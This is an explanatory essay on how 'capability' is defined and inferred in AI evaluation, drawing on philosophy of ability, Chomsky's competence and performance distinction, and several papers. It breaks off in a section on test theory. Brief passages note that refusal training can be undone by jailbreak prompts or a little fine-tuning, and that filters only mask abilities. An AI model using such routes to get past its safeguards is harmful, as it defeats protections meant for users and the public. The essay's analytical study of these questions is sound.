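# What "capability" means in AI evaluation: latent ability and demonstrated performance

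## Three everyday meanings of "capability" and how they apply to a model

In AI evaluation, a capability is something that a model can do, such as translate a sentence, repair a computer program or plan an experiment. Developers, researchers and governments run capability evaluations to find out what a given model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists purposes that range from tracking technical progress to estimating the risk of catastrophic harm. The word also appears in laws and in companies' safety policies, so its meaning can have important practical consequences. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly. They see the answers that a model gave on one occasion, under particular conditions, and infer from them what the model can do. How good that inference is depends partly on what they mean by "can".

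In ordinary English, the sentence "this model is capable of writing a working legal contract" can mean three different things. A lawyer might understand it to mean that anyone who types in the terms of a deal today will get back a working contract. A software company might mean that the model could be used for contract work if it had the right templates, a database of clauses and a lawyer to check the drafts. An engineer might mean that the model writes poor contracts now but would write good ones after further training on good examples. One of these can easily be true of a model while the other two are false.

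### The dictionary senses

The lawyer takes "capability" to mean ability. Merriam-Webster's entry for the word illustrates this sense with a mayor who "has demonstrated his capability to handle municipal problems". The mayor has already handled such problems, and past success is the usual evidence for an ability.

The software company reads "capability" as potential for an indicated use, as in Merriam-Webster's example "nuclear capability". A usage note in Dictionary.com's entry for *capability* distinguishes this from ability with the example of a country that buys uranium. The country gains the capability of making nuclear weapons, but it still needs scientists with the ability to do the work. Potential for a use belongs to the materials, people and equipment together, even if no single part could do the job alone.

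In the engineer's sense, a capability is a capacity to undergo a treatment or be affected by it. Dictionary.com lists this as a separate sense, with the example of glass resisting heat, and Collins English Dictionary's entry for *capability* includes "the capability of a metal to be fused". Dictionaries draw the boundary differently, however. Merriam-Webster puts the same metal example and nuclear capability under one definition, and the Century Dictionary, which Wordnik reproduces, combines the senses as "capacity of undergoing or of doing". The three-way split is therefore a choice, made here because each sense calls for different evidence.

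The receptive sense of the word is old. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Capable* (1913) traces the adjective to a Latin verb meaning "to take, contain" and gives the example of a room capable of holding a large number. The same entry includes a legal sense, the power to bind oneself, as in "a man capable of making a contract". The example sentence doesn't use the legal sense, since a model may be able to draft a contract without having the legal standing to sign it.

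Another sense, close to the engineer's, is potential that nobody has yet developed. Merriam-Webster's example is a vacant urban district with "great capabilities", and Dictionary.com uses the same phrase of a dilapidated house. Unlike the metal, whose treatment is specified, the house could be developed in almost any way. People who speak of a model's "untapped capabilities" tend to shift between this vague sense and the much more definite one of latent ability, which the model already has but does not show under the conditions of the test.

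To check the lawyer's reading, one asks the model for contracts and has lawyers examine them. Checking the engineer's requires carrying out the training, and checking the software company's requires a trial in a working office. The term "capability evaluation" can mislead here, because Carro and colleagues exclude such trials from it. They class studies that measure the effect of a deployed system, usually with human subjects, as impact evaluations. A good result on a capability evaluation in their sense may therefore not answer the software company's question.

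### How a language model is made and tested

Most of the models discussed here are language models. A language model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and there may be more than a trillion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each token that could come next.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, describe the usual stages of training. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, the training pushes up the sum

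L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ),

where uᵢ is the i-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens taken into account and Θ stands for the parameters. Contracts appear nowhere in this formula, and neither does any other task. If the finished model can draft a lease, that is a by-product of learning to predict text that included leases, and its developers have to test it to find out.

Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These may be instructions paired with good answers, or cases from one field, such as law. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while van Duijn and colleagues say a typical fine-tuning run takes minutes to hours. Developers also train models on human judgments about which of two answers is better and, in mathematics and programming, on results from an automatic checker.

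To use the model, a person writes a prompt, which is the text the model will continue or answer. The software then picks the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce a sound contract on one run and a defective one on another. A small change in wording can also change how likely each result is.

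A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Because sampling is random, evaluators sometimes allow several tries and report pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model drafts a working version of a particular contract one time in twenty. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. A firm that can quickly and reliably spot the good draft might well say that the model can write the contract, but a customer who will sign the first draft should say that it can't.

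Evaluators often test a model together with a scaffold, which is software that builds the model's prompts, runs tools such as a search engine, stores notes and lets the model try again. Van Duijn and colleagues call this a harness. Their textbook mentions language models that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi but played reasonably once a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Whether this counts as a gain in capability depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its scaffold.

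The background conditions of a test are everything about it other than the model and the question, such as tools, temperature, token limits and prompt wording. Elicitation means adjusting these conditions, or even fine-tuning the model, to get its best possible performance.

Propensity is how often a model does something unprompted or in ordinary use, as opposed to whether it can. A model might be able to slip a one-sided clause into a contract but almost never do so unless a user asks. A test of ability would show that the model can do this but could miss how rarely it does.

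### Powers in Locke and Aristotle

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), John Locke distinguished active power, the ability to make a change, from passive power, the ability to receive one. Fire has a power to melt gold, and gold "has a power to be melted". Locke added that people infer both powers whenever they observe a change. Both are also involved in fine-tuning. If a month of training on contracts turns a model from a poor drafter into a good one, the result reflects the model's passive power and the active power of that particular training. A weaker set of examples might not have improved the same model.

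Locke's own standard for active power was strict. He doubted that a billiard ball shows any when it strikes another, since it only passes on motion it received. By that standard, a model that writes when a user prompts it might have no active power. Evaluators mean something less demanding by "ability", roughly that the model writes the contract when someone asks for it, though philosophers have found it hard to state exactly what this requires.

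Aristotle draws a finer distinction in *On the Soul*, where he describes three senses in which someone can be called "a knower". Any human being is a knower in a weak sense, because humans can learn. A person who has studied grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because they can use the knowledge at will if nothing external prevents it. Someone who is recognising a particular letter A right now is a knower in the fullest sense. Aristotle compares the first two to a boy and a grown man, since we might say of either that he may become a general. Scholars call these two first and second potentiality, and Burnyeat takes the distinction between them to be the positive aim of the chapter.

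These cases carry over to models quite well. A pretrained model that writes bad contracts but would write good ones after fine-tuning is like the person who could learn grammar. A model that would write a good contract on request, but is idle or answering questions about cooking, is like the person who has learned it. The third case is a model that is writing the contract. Aristotle also held that the two steps between these cases differ in kind. Learning alters the learner, but he thought it absurd to say that building alters a builder. Similarly, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but prompting does not.

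The fit is imperfect. Users can put a few sample contracts into the prompt, and the model's drafts may improve. Van Duijn and colleagues call this in-context learning, although no parameter changes. By Aristotle's criterion, the model is exercising an ability it already has, but a teacher who saw the drafts improve might say that it had learned. Fine-tuning does change parameters, yet an hour of it might either teach a model to draft contracts or only remove an obstacle to an ability already present. Aristotle's proviso about external hindrance allows for the second possibility.

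### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, the speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would mirror competence only in an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Real speakers struggle with a phrase like "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", although they easily follow the same rules in shorter sentences. Chomsky considered sentences with such phrases grammatical but hardly acceptable, and attributed the difficulty to finite memory.

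This explanation predicts which failures should occur, so it can't be used to excuse just any failure. Limited memory should make nested sentences hard, but not sentences that only grow at the end, such as "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese". Chomsky reported roughly this pattern.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply the distinction to machines, and illustrated how with two cases from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support, as if surprised, and this test requires no control of the hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the obstacle. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases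 but never the syntax. Removing the suspected obstacle showed that the babies had the competence and gave better evidence that Nim lacked it.

Chomsky's definition refers to knowledge, which some people would not attribute to a machine. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt it, defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. They give the example of a student who knows the material but fails the exam out of anxiety, and another who knows nothing but passes by cheating. An examiner who went by marks alone would misjudge both. Millière and Rathkopf think that language model researchers watch for cases like the cheating student but tend to overlook cases like the anxious one.

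Language models have famously had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes this to tokens, since the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to single letters. The mistake is then more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that the model cannot count.

It is not always clear what counts as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" One group found that language models did as well as the average person or better. Another group scrambled the order of the alphabet, saw the scores fall and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Giving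 the models that tool can partly test this reply, but someone still has to decide whether counting is part of the ability, which no experiment can settle. A model drafting contracts has met an obstacle outside drafting if it cannot produce the file format a firm uses, but it is bad at drafting if it loses track of its own defined terms by page forty.

A model can also resemble the cheating student if benchmark questions leak into its training data, because it may then reproduce answers it has already seen. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a system that does sums by looking them up in a giant table of memorised problems. It would score perfectly until it was given a sum outside the table. Similarly, a model that recites a standard lease from its training data could seem able to draft leases until it was asked to write one for an unusual deal.

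A score can overstate a model's ability even when the model hasn't memorised the answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with paired versions of questions about what is in front of or behind what, linked in chains of increasing length. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 98.3% accuracy on chains of length 4 and 73.1% on chains of length 1,024. At the longer length, it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. In nearly a third of pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the relation. Consistency alone would not prove such a grasp, because some weaker models were more consistent by giving the same wrong answer twice.

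## Conceptual analysis of when a model can do something

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it means to say that a person can do something, largely because the answer bears on free will. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply that work to machine learning models. They start with a bad definition of ability and repair it to get one that evaluators can use.

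### From one success to the orthodox analysis

One of their main examples is the ability to add two-digit numbers. An evaluator first has to decide what counts as doing this by choosing questions, such as the pair 23 and 34, and a rule for success, such as answering 57. The evaluator also needs a template that turns each pair into a prompt, such as "What is 23 + 34?", and this template is one of the background conditions.

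Harding and Sharadin think that a model's answer to one addition question, under one set of conditions, doesn't settle whether it can add. A model that can't add may get the answer right, and one that can may get it wrong. They use these failures of the naive test to work out what a better account must do.

An account of when a model can do something must require reliability. A program that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, with equal probability, could produce any text that a language model has ever produced, including correct answers to sums. If it chooses from 50,000 tokens and the answer to a sum is the single token "57", its chance of answering correctly is one in 50,000. It would produce a correct ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Nobody would say that this program can add, yet it would score well on pass@k if k were large enough. With 50,000 attempts at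 the sum, it would have about a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model succeeds over a range of questions. How often is enough depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that a single instance of hate speech may be cause for concern.

In one sense, a single success still proves ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines a child, Susie, who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He argues that if she tries at 3 pm and hits it, then she was able to hit it at 3 pm. His evidence is that people put the chance that she is able to hit it at 0.1%, whereas the chance would be zero if ability required control over the result. But this is a specific ability, tied to one occasion, and evaluators' claims about models are mostly about general ability. Mandelkern thinks everyone agrees that one lucky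 throw doesn't show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general.

English makes it easy to confuse latent ability with demonstrated performance. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, point out that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" has a prominent reading on which Luc did lift it. Similarly, "the model was able to repair the program" may report only one repair, which doesn't show what the model can generally do.

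A better account must also distinguish competence from performance. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries even if he makes mistakes in a badly lit room. Similarly, researchers have raised models' scores by asking for step-by-step reasoning and by changing how text is split into tokens, and it seems natural to say that the models had the ability all along.

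These two requirements lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most practitioners rely on:

*A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at the task.*

The analysis comes from work on the word "can" by David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer in the 1970s. On their view, saying that someone can do something means that their doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context of the conversation determines which facts. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, given the facts about their larynxes and nervous systems. In a context that also included the fact that he had never learned Finnish, he could not speak it. Claims about models depend on context in the same way. If we hold fixed only a model's architecture, it may be true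 that the model can draft contracts, since suitable training would produce parameters that let it do so. The same claim may be false if we also hold fixed its present parameters. Two evaluators who agree about every fact can therefore disagree about what a model "can" do, because they hold different facts fixed.

### The answer 57

The orthodox analysis fails a further requirement, which Harding and Sharadin call non-coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to pick 57.

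Even if the orthodox analysis requires reliable success, which would exclude a model that always outputs 57 because it gets nearly every other sum wrong, it still implies that a model that can only copy is able to add. A template can be any function from questions to prompts, so some template puts the correct answer to each sum in the prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. With that template, the copying model gets every sum right.

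An evaluator would notice such a template at once. Other coincidences are harder to see. A model may have memorised the answers to a test, or may follow a shortcut that happens to work on the test's questions. Researchers look for both by changing the questions. Kevin could fool an examiner in similar ways. He might remember these particular vases from an earlier visit, or sort them by wear on a day when the most battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin would still say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he did it with a shortcut that worked on every vase.

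### The conditional analysis

In 1912 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something if they would do it if they chose to. Later versions replaced "chose" with "tried". Harding and Sharadin add a condition of this kind to the orthodox analysis:

*A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, then the output succeeds.*

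This account says that the model succeeds when it "tries", where "tries" is shorthand for a claim about which explanation of the outputs works best. It doesn't imply that the model has a will or wants anything. Explanations can be compared by how well they predict what the model would have produced if the input had been different.

Under one possible behavioural test, an output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. For example, suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not.

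A model instructed to output 57 fails the test because it will still output 57 when the 23 in the sum is changed to 24. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 also fails, because it will probably give a new answer when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus", although the sum is the same. Evaluators can also directly test the rival explanation that the first model is repeating a number on request. If it is, changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 should produce 61, while changing "output" to "say" should make no difference.

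A wrong answer can still count as an attempt, since people and models can try and fail. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators run their questions under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and calculate the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model refuses or changes the subject on 80 of 100 sums and gets 19 of the other 20 right. An ordinary benchmark would score it at 19%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%.

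Mandelkern finds the same pattern in everyday judgments about people. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will put her on the court to take one. The chance that she will score is therefore 2%, but the natural answer for the chance that she *can* score is 10%.

Separating attempts from successes also helps explain why different ways of prompting work. On Harding and Sharadin's account, worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

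### Trouble with the test

Discarding outputs can mislead. The 20 sums that remain in the example may be the easy ones. If no attempts remain, it is trivially true that every attempt succeeded. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution about any ability that a model tries to use on only a narrow range of questions.

A less obvious problem is that the behavioural test and the definition can give different results when a model's errors are systematic. For example, a model that never carries answers 51 to 27 + 34 and 52 to 28 + 34, however the user words the question. The behavioural test counts these answers as attempts at addition. But "it adds each column and never carries" predicts them better than "it adds", so by the definition the model isn't trying to add. The evaluator should then discard its mistakes as non-attempts, even though they look like the best evidence that it can't add.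 This conflict arises whenever an evaluator can describe a model's errors precisely enough to treat them as success at something else.

The test can't be used for some tasks because every change to the input is relevant. Harding and Sharadin give the example of translation, where a change to the source text generally requires a change to the translation. Contract drafting poses a related problem because two runs on the same prompt will rarely produce the same forty pages, so we can hardly expect identical drafts when the prompt changes slightly. An evaluator could compare the obligations in the two drafts instead of the wording, but would need a lawyer to judge which differences matter.

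The test also can't separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. Harding and Sharadin think many philosophically interesting cases are like this, such as distinguishing genuine understanding of language from mere sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. Even when two explanations predict different outputs, a finite set of outputs may not be enough to decide between them. Psychologists studying humans can rely on assumptions about how minds work, but many of these may be false of a language model. Evaluators may therefore have to examine the model's internal computations to find out what it was trying to do.

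It is especially hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Under both the orthodox analysis and the conditional one, a model lacks an ability only if *no* background conditions would bring it out, and nobody can try them all. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Anwar and colleagues, similarly concludes that current methods such as prompting and fine-tuning can reveal an ability but can't rigorously show that a model lacks it. A failed search is still evidence that the ability is absent, and a more thorough search provides stronger evidence.

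### Perfect refusal and the red candy

Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, usually using human judgments. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training generally leaves the underlying abilities unchanged. It changes the parameters relatively little, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and users can get around it with jailbreak prompts. On this view, a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech can still write it but has a lower propensity to do so, meaning that it tries much less often.

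Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would then say that the training had removed the ability. The conditional analysis seems to imply that the model could still have it, because it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

This is a version of an objection that Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised against conditional analyses in the 1960s. Kittle (2023) retells Lehrer's example in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. Someone offers a bowl of red candy to Larry, whose pathological aversion to it is so strong that he is unable to try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed. It seems clear that Larry can't take the candy, but the simple conditional analysis implies that he can.

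Harding and Sharadin answer with an amendment from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016). On this theory, a person can do something if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they tried to do that action, they would do the thing. The two actions may differ. Mandelkern gives the example of an elevator with crossed wires, in which the button for the third floor leads to the second. A passenger can get to the second floor, but only by trying to get to the third. If Larry's phobia is so severe that taking the candy is not practically available to him, the theory correctly implies that he can't take it.

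For a text-only model, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to doing it. An ordinary model that refuses to write hate speech might still agree to write a speech for the villain of a novel and produce hate speech in the attempt, which would be enough for it to have the ability. A perfectly trained model would have no available action that might lead it to produce hate speech, so it lacks the ability under the amended analysis.

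Kittle thinks that the amendment fails, at least for people. Mandelkern and colleagues explain practical availability in terms of what a person *could* reasonably decide to do, which is uncomfortably close to what they set out to explain. Kittle adds that philosophers who analyse ability in terms of trying usually equate trying with acting. If they are right, whether Larry can try is the same question as whether he can act, and the analysis is circular. Kittle also changes the example so that Larry doesn't know about his phobia. Larry can then consider the candy and decide to take it, so taking it counts as available, but he still can't try to take it.

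Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, are more pessimistic still. They argue that the best recent conditional accounts take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, and that probably no such account will explain what ability is. They allow that a theory of what ability *sentences* mean may take some such notion for granted.

Harding and Sharadin are less open to the charge of circularity than the philosophers they borrow from, because they define availability by a probability and trying by an explanation, and neither definition mentions what the model can do. But the usual formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a chance above zero. Unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, every text is available to some tiny degree, as it is to UNIFORM. The perfectly trained model therefore lacks the ability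 only if someone sets a threshold below which a probability is too small to count. The exact threshold hardly matters for a poor sonnet, but it might for instructions to make a weapon, since a determined user can sample millions of times.

People ascribe abilities to many things that can't try, such as Kittle's example of an asteroid that can cause a mass extinction, so an account of model ability could perhaps drop the idea that models try. Mandelkern replies that some of these cases involve a hidden agent. "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" means roughly that it will carry the weight if someone tries loading it. Similarly, we could say that a model can add if it produces the right sum whenever a user tries to get one. But a user who already knows that the sum is 57 can get it by telling the model to output 57. To exclude that case, an evaluator has to consider what the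 model was doing as well as what the user wanted.

### Where the model ends

Whether a language model can do something depends on what counts as the model, which is not obvious. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that scores each possible next token. The architecture and parameters completely determine this function. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling method, any hidden instructions from the developer, content filters and tools.

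They regard this as largely a convention, and their rule for choosing one is that evaluators may as well treat any feature they keep the same in every test as part of the model. When a scaffold becomes very complex, for instance by chaining many calls to a language model, they would call the result a new model.

*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) defines what a system can do partly by which actions are available to it through the model, interpreter, tools, permissions and environment. If a company withdraws a model's permission to send email, the system loses a capability under this definition, whereas only the background conditions have changed under Harding and Sharadin's.

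Treating tools as background conditions has the awkward consequence that any model that can use a calculator can add. One possible set of conditions includes a calculator, and a model that passes each sum to it and copies out the result will satisfy the behavioural test, since its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. The requirement of non-coincidence doesn't exclude this case, because the success is no accident. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can add unaided has to rule out calculators explicitly.

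Fine-tuning raises the question of whether the model is still the same model afterward. Harding and Sharadin hold that it is a new one, because fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts with the old one's parameters. Success after fine-tuning is therefore direct evidence of what the new model can do and only indirect evidence of what the old one could do, though the indirect evidence is stronger when less training was needed. They suggest that the computing power used in fine-tuning might measure how hard an ability is to bring out, and researchers have since measured how much training various abilities take.

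This way of counting models can mislead someone making a safety decision. Suppose again that a model refuses perfectly, but ten minutes of fine-tuning would turn it into one that writes hate speech. Strictly speaking, the first model lacks the ability and a different model has it. That should give little reassurance to a developer who is about to publish the parameters, because anyone who downloads them can make the second model from the first.

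### Comparing two models fairly

An example from Kittle suggests that it can be unfair to compare two models using the same prompts and settings. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to heavy metal. Marty can do it too, but only while listening to classical music. No single set of conditions would show both abilities, and it is hard to say what the "normal" conditions for memorising cards would be. Kittle concludes that when people ascribe a general ability, the conditions that matter depend on what the speaker has in mind.

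Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best, because a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. They contrast this with HELM, a large evaluation project that by design used the same prompting strategy for all models. Customised prompts could give away the answers, but the conditional analysis guards against this by counting only genuine attempts.

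This kind of comparison shows what each model can do with the best prompt. Ordinary users have never seen that prompt, so they are like Jim in another of Mandelkern's examples. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which engages the autopilot, and he doesn't know which. It is natural to say the chance that he can engage it is 10%, since he would have to guess, but also natural to say it is 100%, since one of the buttons he can press will certainly do it. If we say a model can do something whenever *some* prompt works, we are giving the second kind of answer.

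### General ability and ability in one deployment

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that "can" sometimes ascribes an ability, sometimes an opportunity and sometimes both. As Kittle quotes him, a person with both "really actually fully can here and now". A good swimmer tied to a chair has the ability to save a drowning child but not the opportunity.

Harding and Sharadin make a related distinction between a model's generic and deployment-specific abilities. A model has a generic ability under at least some background conditions, and a deployment-specific ability in a particular setting, such as a company's website. To test for a deployment-specific ability, an evaluator keeps fixed whatever the company keeps fixed and varies only what users can vary, which is often just the prompt. The test questions should also resemble those the model will be asked in use.

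Content filters show why the distinction is useful. Suppose a company puts a perfect filter between its model and its users, so that the filtered model can't deliver hate speech. The model itself keeps the generic ability to produce it, which the filter merely masks. Philosophers use the word "mask" for cases like a vase in thick bubble wrap. People can still break vases in general, even if they can't break this one until they unwrap it. The model's generic ability matters if someone steals the parameters and runs the model without the filter.

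A model can also have a deployment-specific ability without the generic one. If it has memorised the answers to a fixed set of questions and its users ask only those, it will serve them well. Kevin could likewise make a living at an auction house that handled only vases he had seen before.

Refusal training is harder to classify than a filter because it changes the model's parameters. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses people who know how to do something but are unable to do it, such as an English speaker with a brain lesion, and argues that removing some impediment would be enough to restore the ability. By that standard, refusal training has masked an ability if a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can restore it, and has eliminated the ability if the model would have to learn the task again from the beginning.

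### Rival definitions

Developers were already using the idea that an ability can be present but hidden. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer programs. An appendix counts a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. Either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that people can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery", or by some other technique that draws on latent abilities rather than adding new ones. The second is that the model can do another task that requires the ability to do the first.

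Each condition leaves a hard problem unsolved. To apply the first, one must already be able to tell a latent ability from a new one, and the second depends on knowing what a task requires. For example, a model might be able to draft a consistent forty-page contract without keeping track of its defined terms, by some method people don't use, even if the task seems to require it. The wider definition to which these conditions belong has "various problems and subtleties", according to a footnote.

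OpenAI's researchers used the definition in an experiment. They gave Codex programming problems preceded by three worked examples, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the models to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the models were capable of better code than they wrote. They considered whether the buggy examples had made the models incapable of good code in that context, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the training data had contained plenty of bad code. Under the conditional analysis, Codex was directed at continuing in the style of the buggy examples, so its bugs were not failed attempts at correct code.

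Anwar and colleagues complain that researchers often settle disputes about abilities informally, and describe three ways to be more rigorous. One is to name the inputs for which a claim holds, written f|_A ≈ g, which means that the model f behaves like the function g over the domain A. For example, g might be addition and A all pairs of two-digit numbers, in which case the claim doesn't cover ten-digit numbers. Evaluators still test only a sample of the domain, so they need mathematical or statistical reasons to think that the model behaves the same way on the rest.

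Another option is to look for abilities inside the model. On this view, a model can add if some part of its network computes sums, even if that part is never active. The model that always refuses might then still be able to write hate speech, and evaluators would have reason to worry that fine-tuning could bring that behavior back. However, such parts are technically difficult to find.

The remaining option comes from psychometrics, the statistical study of mental abilities. Researchers take the scores of many models on many questions, look for a few hidden factors that explain most of the differences between models, and treat those factors as abilities. However, a factor need not match anything that people would recognise as an ability, and Anwar and colleagues warn that naming it can create false beliefs.

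Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability by a threshold. Let m(M; q, p) be the score of model M on question q with prompt p. The capability is present if the average score over the relevant questions and prompts,

E[m(M; q, p)],

stays significantly above a baseline τ and doesn't depend on minor changes of wording. If a capability is not present in this sense, it may still be latent, which means that prompting or steering can bring it out. (Steering means adding numbers to the model's internal state while it runs.) If the model needs training to acquire it, then the capability is absent.

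Because it uses an average, this definition is stricter than the orthodox analysis. Suppose a model adds perfectly with one prompt in a hundred and produces nonsense with the others. Under the orthodox analysis, it can add. Its average score is 1%, so by the threshold definition the capability is not present, though it is latent. The definition also conflicts with the Codex paper over fine-tuning. If a model can draft sound contracts after an hour of training on a few good examples, the Codex paper may take this as evidence that the ability was latent, while Balasubramanian and colleagues would say it was absent before the training.

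Balasubramanian and colleagues report results that challenge the boundary their own definitions draw. They compared two versions of a small model, one with further training and one without, and used the difference to steer a larger model that had not received that training. The larger model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for a version of it that had been trained further. The skill seems to have been latent in the larger model, even though prompting alone had not brought it out and the steering relied on another model's training. They call their definitions "functionally incomplete" and suggest that a better one would be based on how well researchers can isolate an ability inside the model.

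Other researchers define capability without referring to hidden abilities. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) limits its 14 categories of capability to observable behaviour and function. These definitions are easy to apply and require evaluators to state their background conditions. But if the protocol is poor, evaluators who use these definitions cannot say that the model could have done better.

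The table applies five of these definitions to a model that drafts bad contracts when a user simply asks for one.

| Definition | One unusual prompt makes it draft well | It copies a good contract from the prompt | An hour of fine-tuning makes it draft well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox analysis | It can draft contracts | It can draft contracts | The new model can |
| Harding and Sharadin | It can draft contracts | No evidence that it can | The new model can, which is indirect evidence about the old one |
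| Codex paper | It can draft contracts | Unclear | It could all along, if the training added no new ability |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | The capability is latent | Depends on which prompts enter the average | The capability was absent |
| *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* | It can, if the protocol includes the prompt | It can, if the protocol allows copying | It can, if the protocol includes the training |

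Anwar and colleagues ask researchers to say which conception of ability they are using whenever they claim that a model has or lacks one. Otherwise, they warn, the literature will accumulate results that seem to contradict each other but are about different things.

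## Statistical models that infer ability from test scores

Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that even researchers who report only a benchmark score rely on some view of what "can" means. To treat the score as a measure of capability, they have to assume something about how ability produces answers. Reporting the percentage correct relies on one such assumption, and other assumptions can give different results from the same answers.

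Jo and Wilson contrast language models with a program that detects a rare disease. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but useless, so evaluators count how many sick patients a program catches and how many false alarms it raises. They know what to measure because they know what the program is for. A general-purpose language model has no single task to measure, and one question in a broad benchmark such as MMLU-Pro may call for factual recall, reading and several kinds of reasoning. When the score goes up, it is unclear which of these improved.

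Psychologists have worked on the same problem with human test-takers for about a century. Their statistical models usually treat ability as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe but estimate from the answers. "Latent" here means only that the quantity is unobserved, which is a weaker meaning than it has in "latent ability". These methods also count a refusal as a failure unless the evaluator removes it first.

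### Four theories of what a score measures

The oldest of the four, classical test theory, has the simplest formula:

φ = θ + ε

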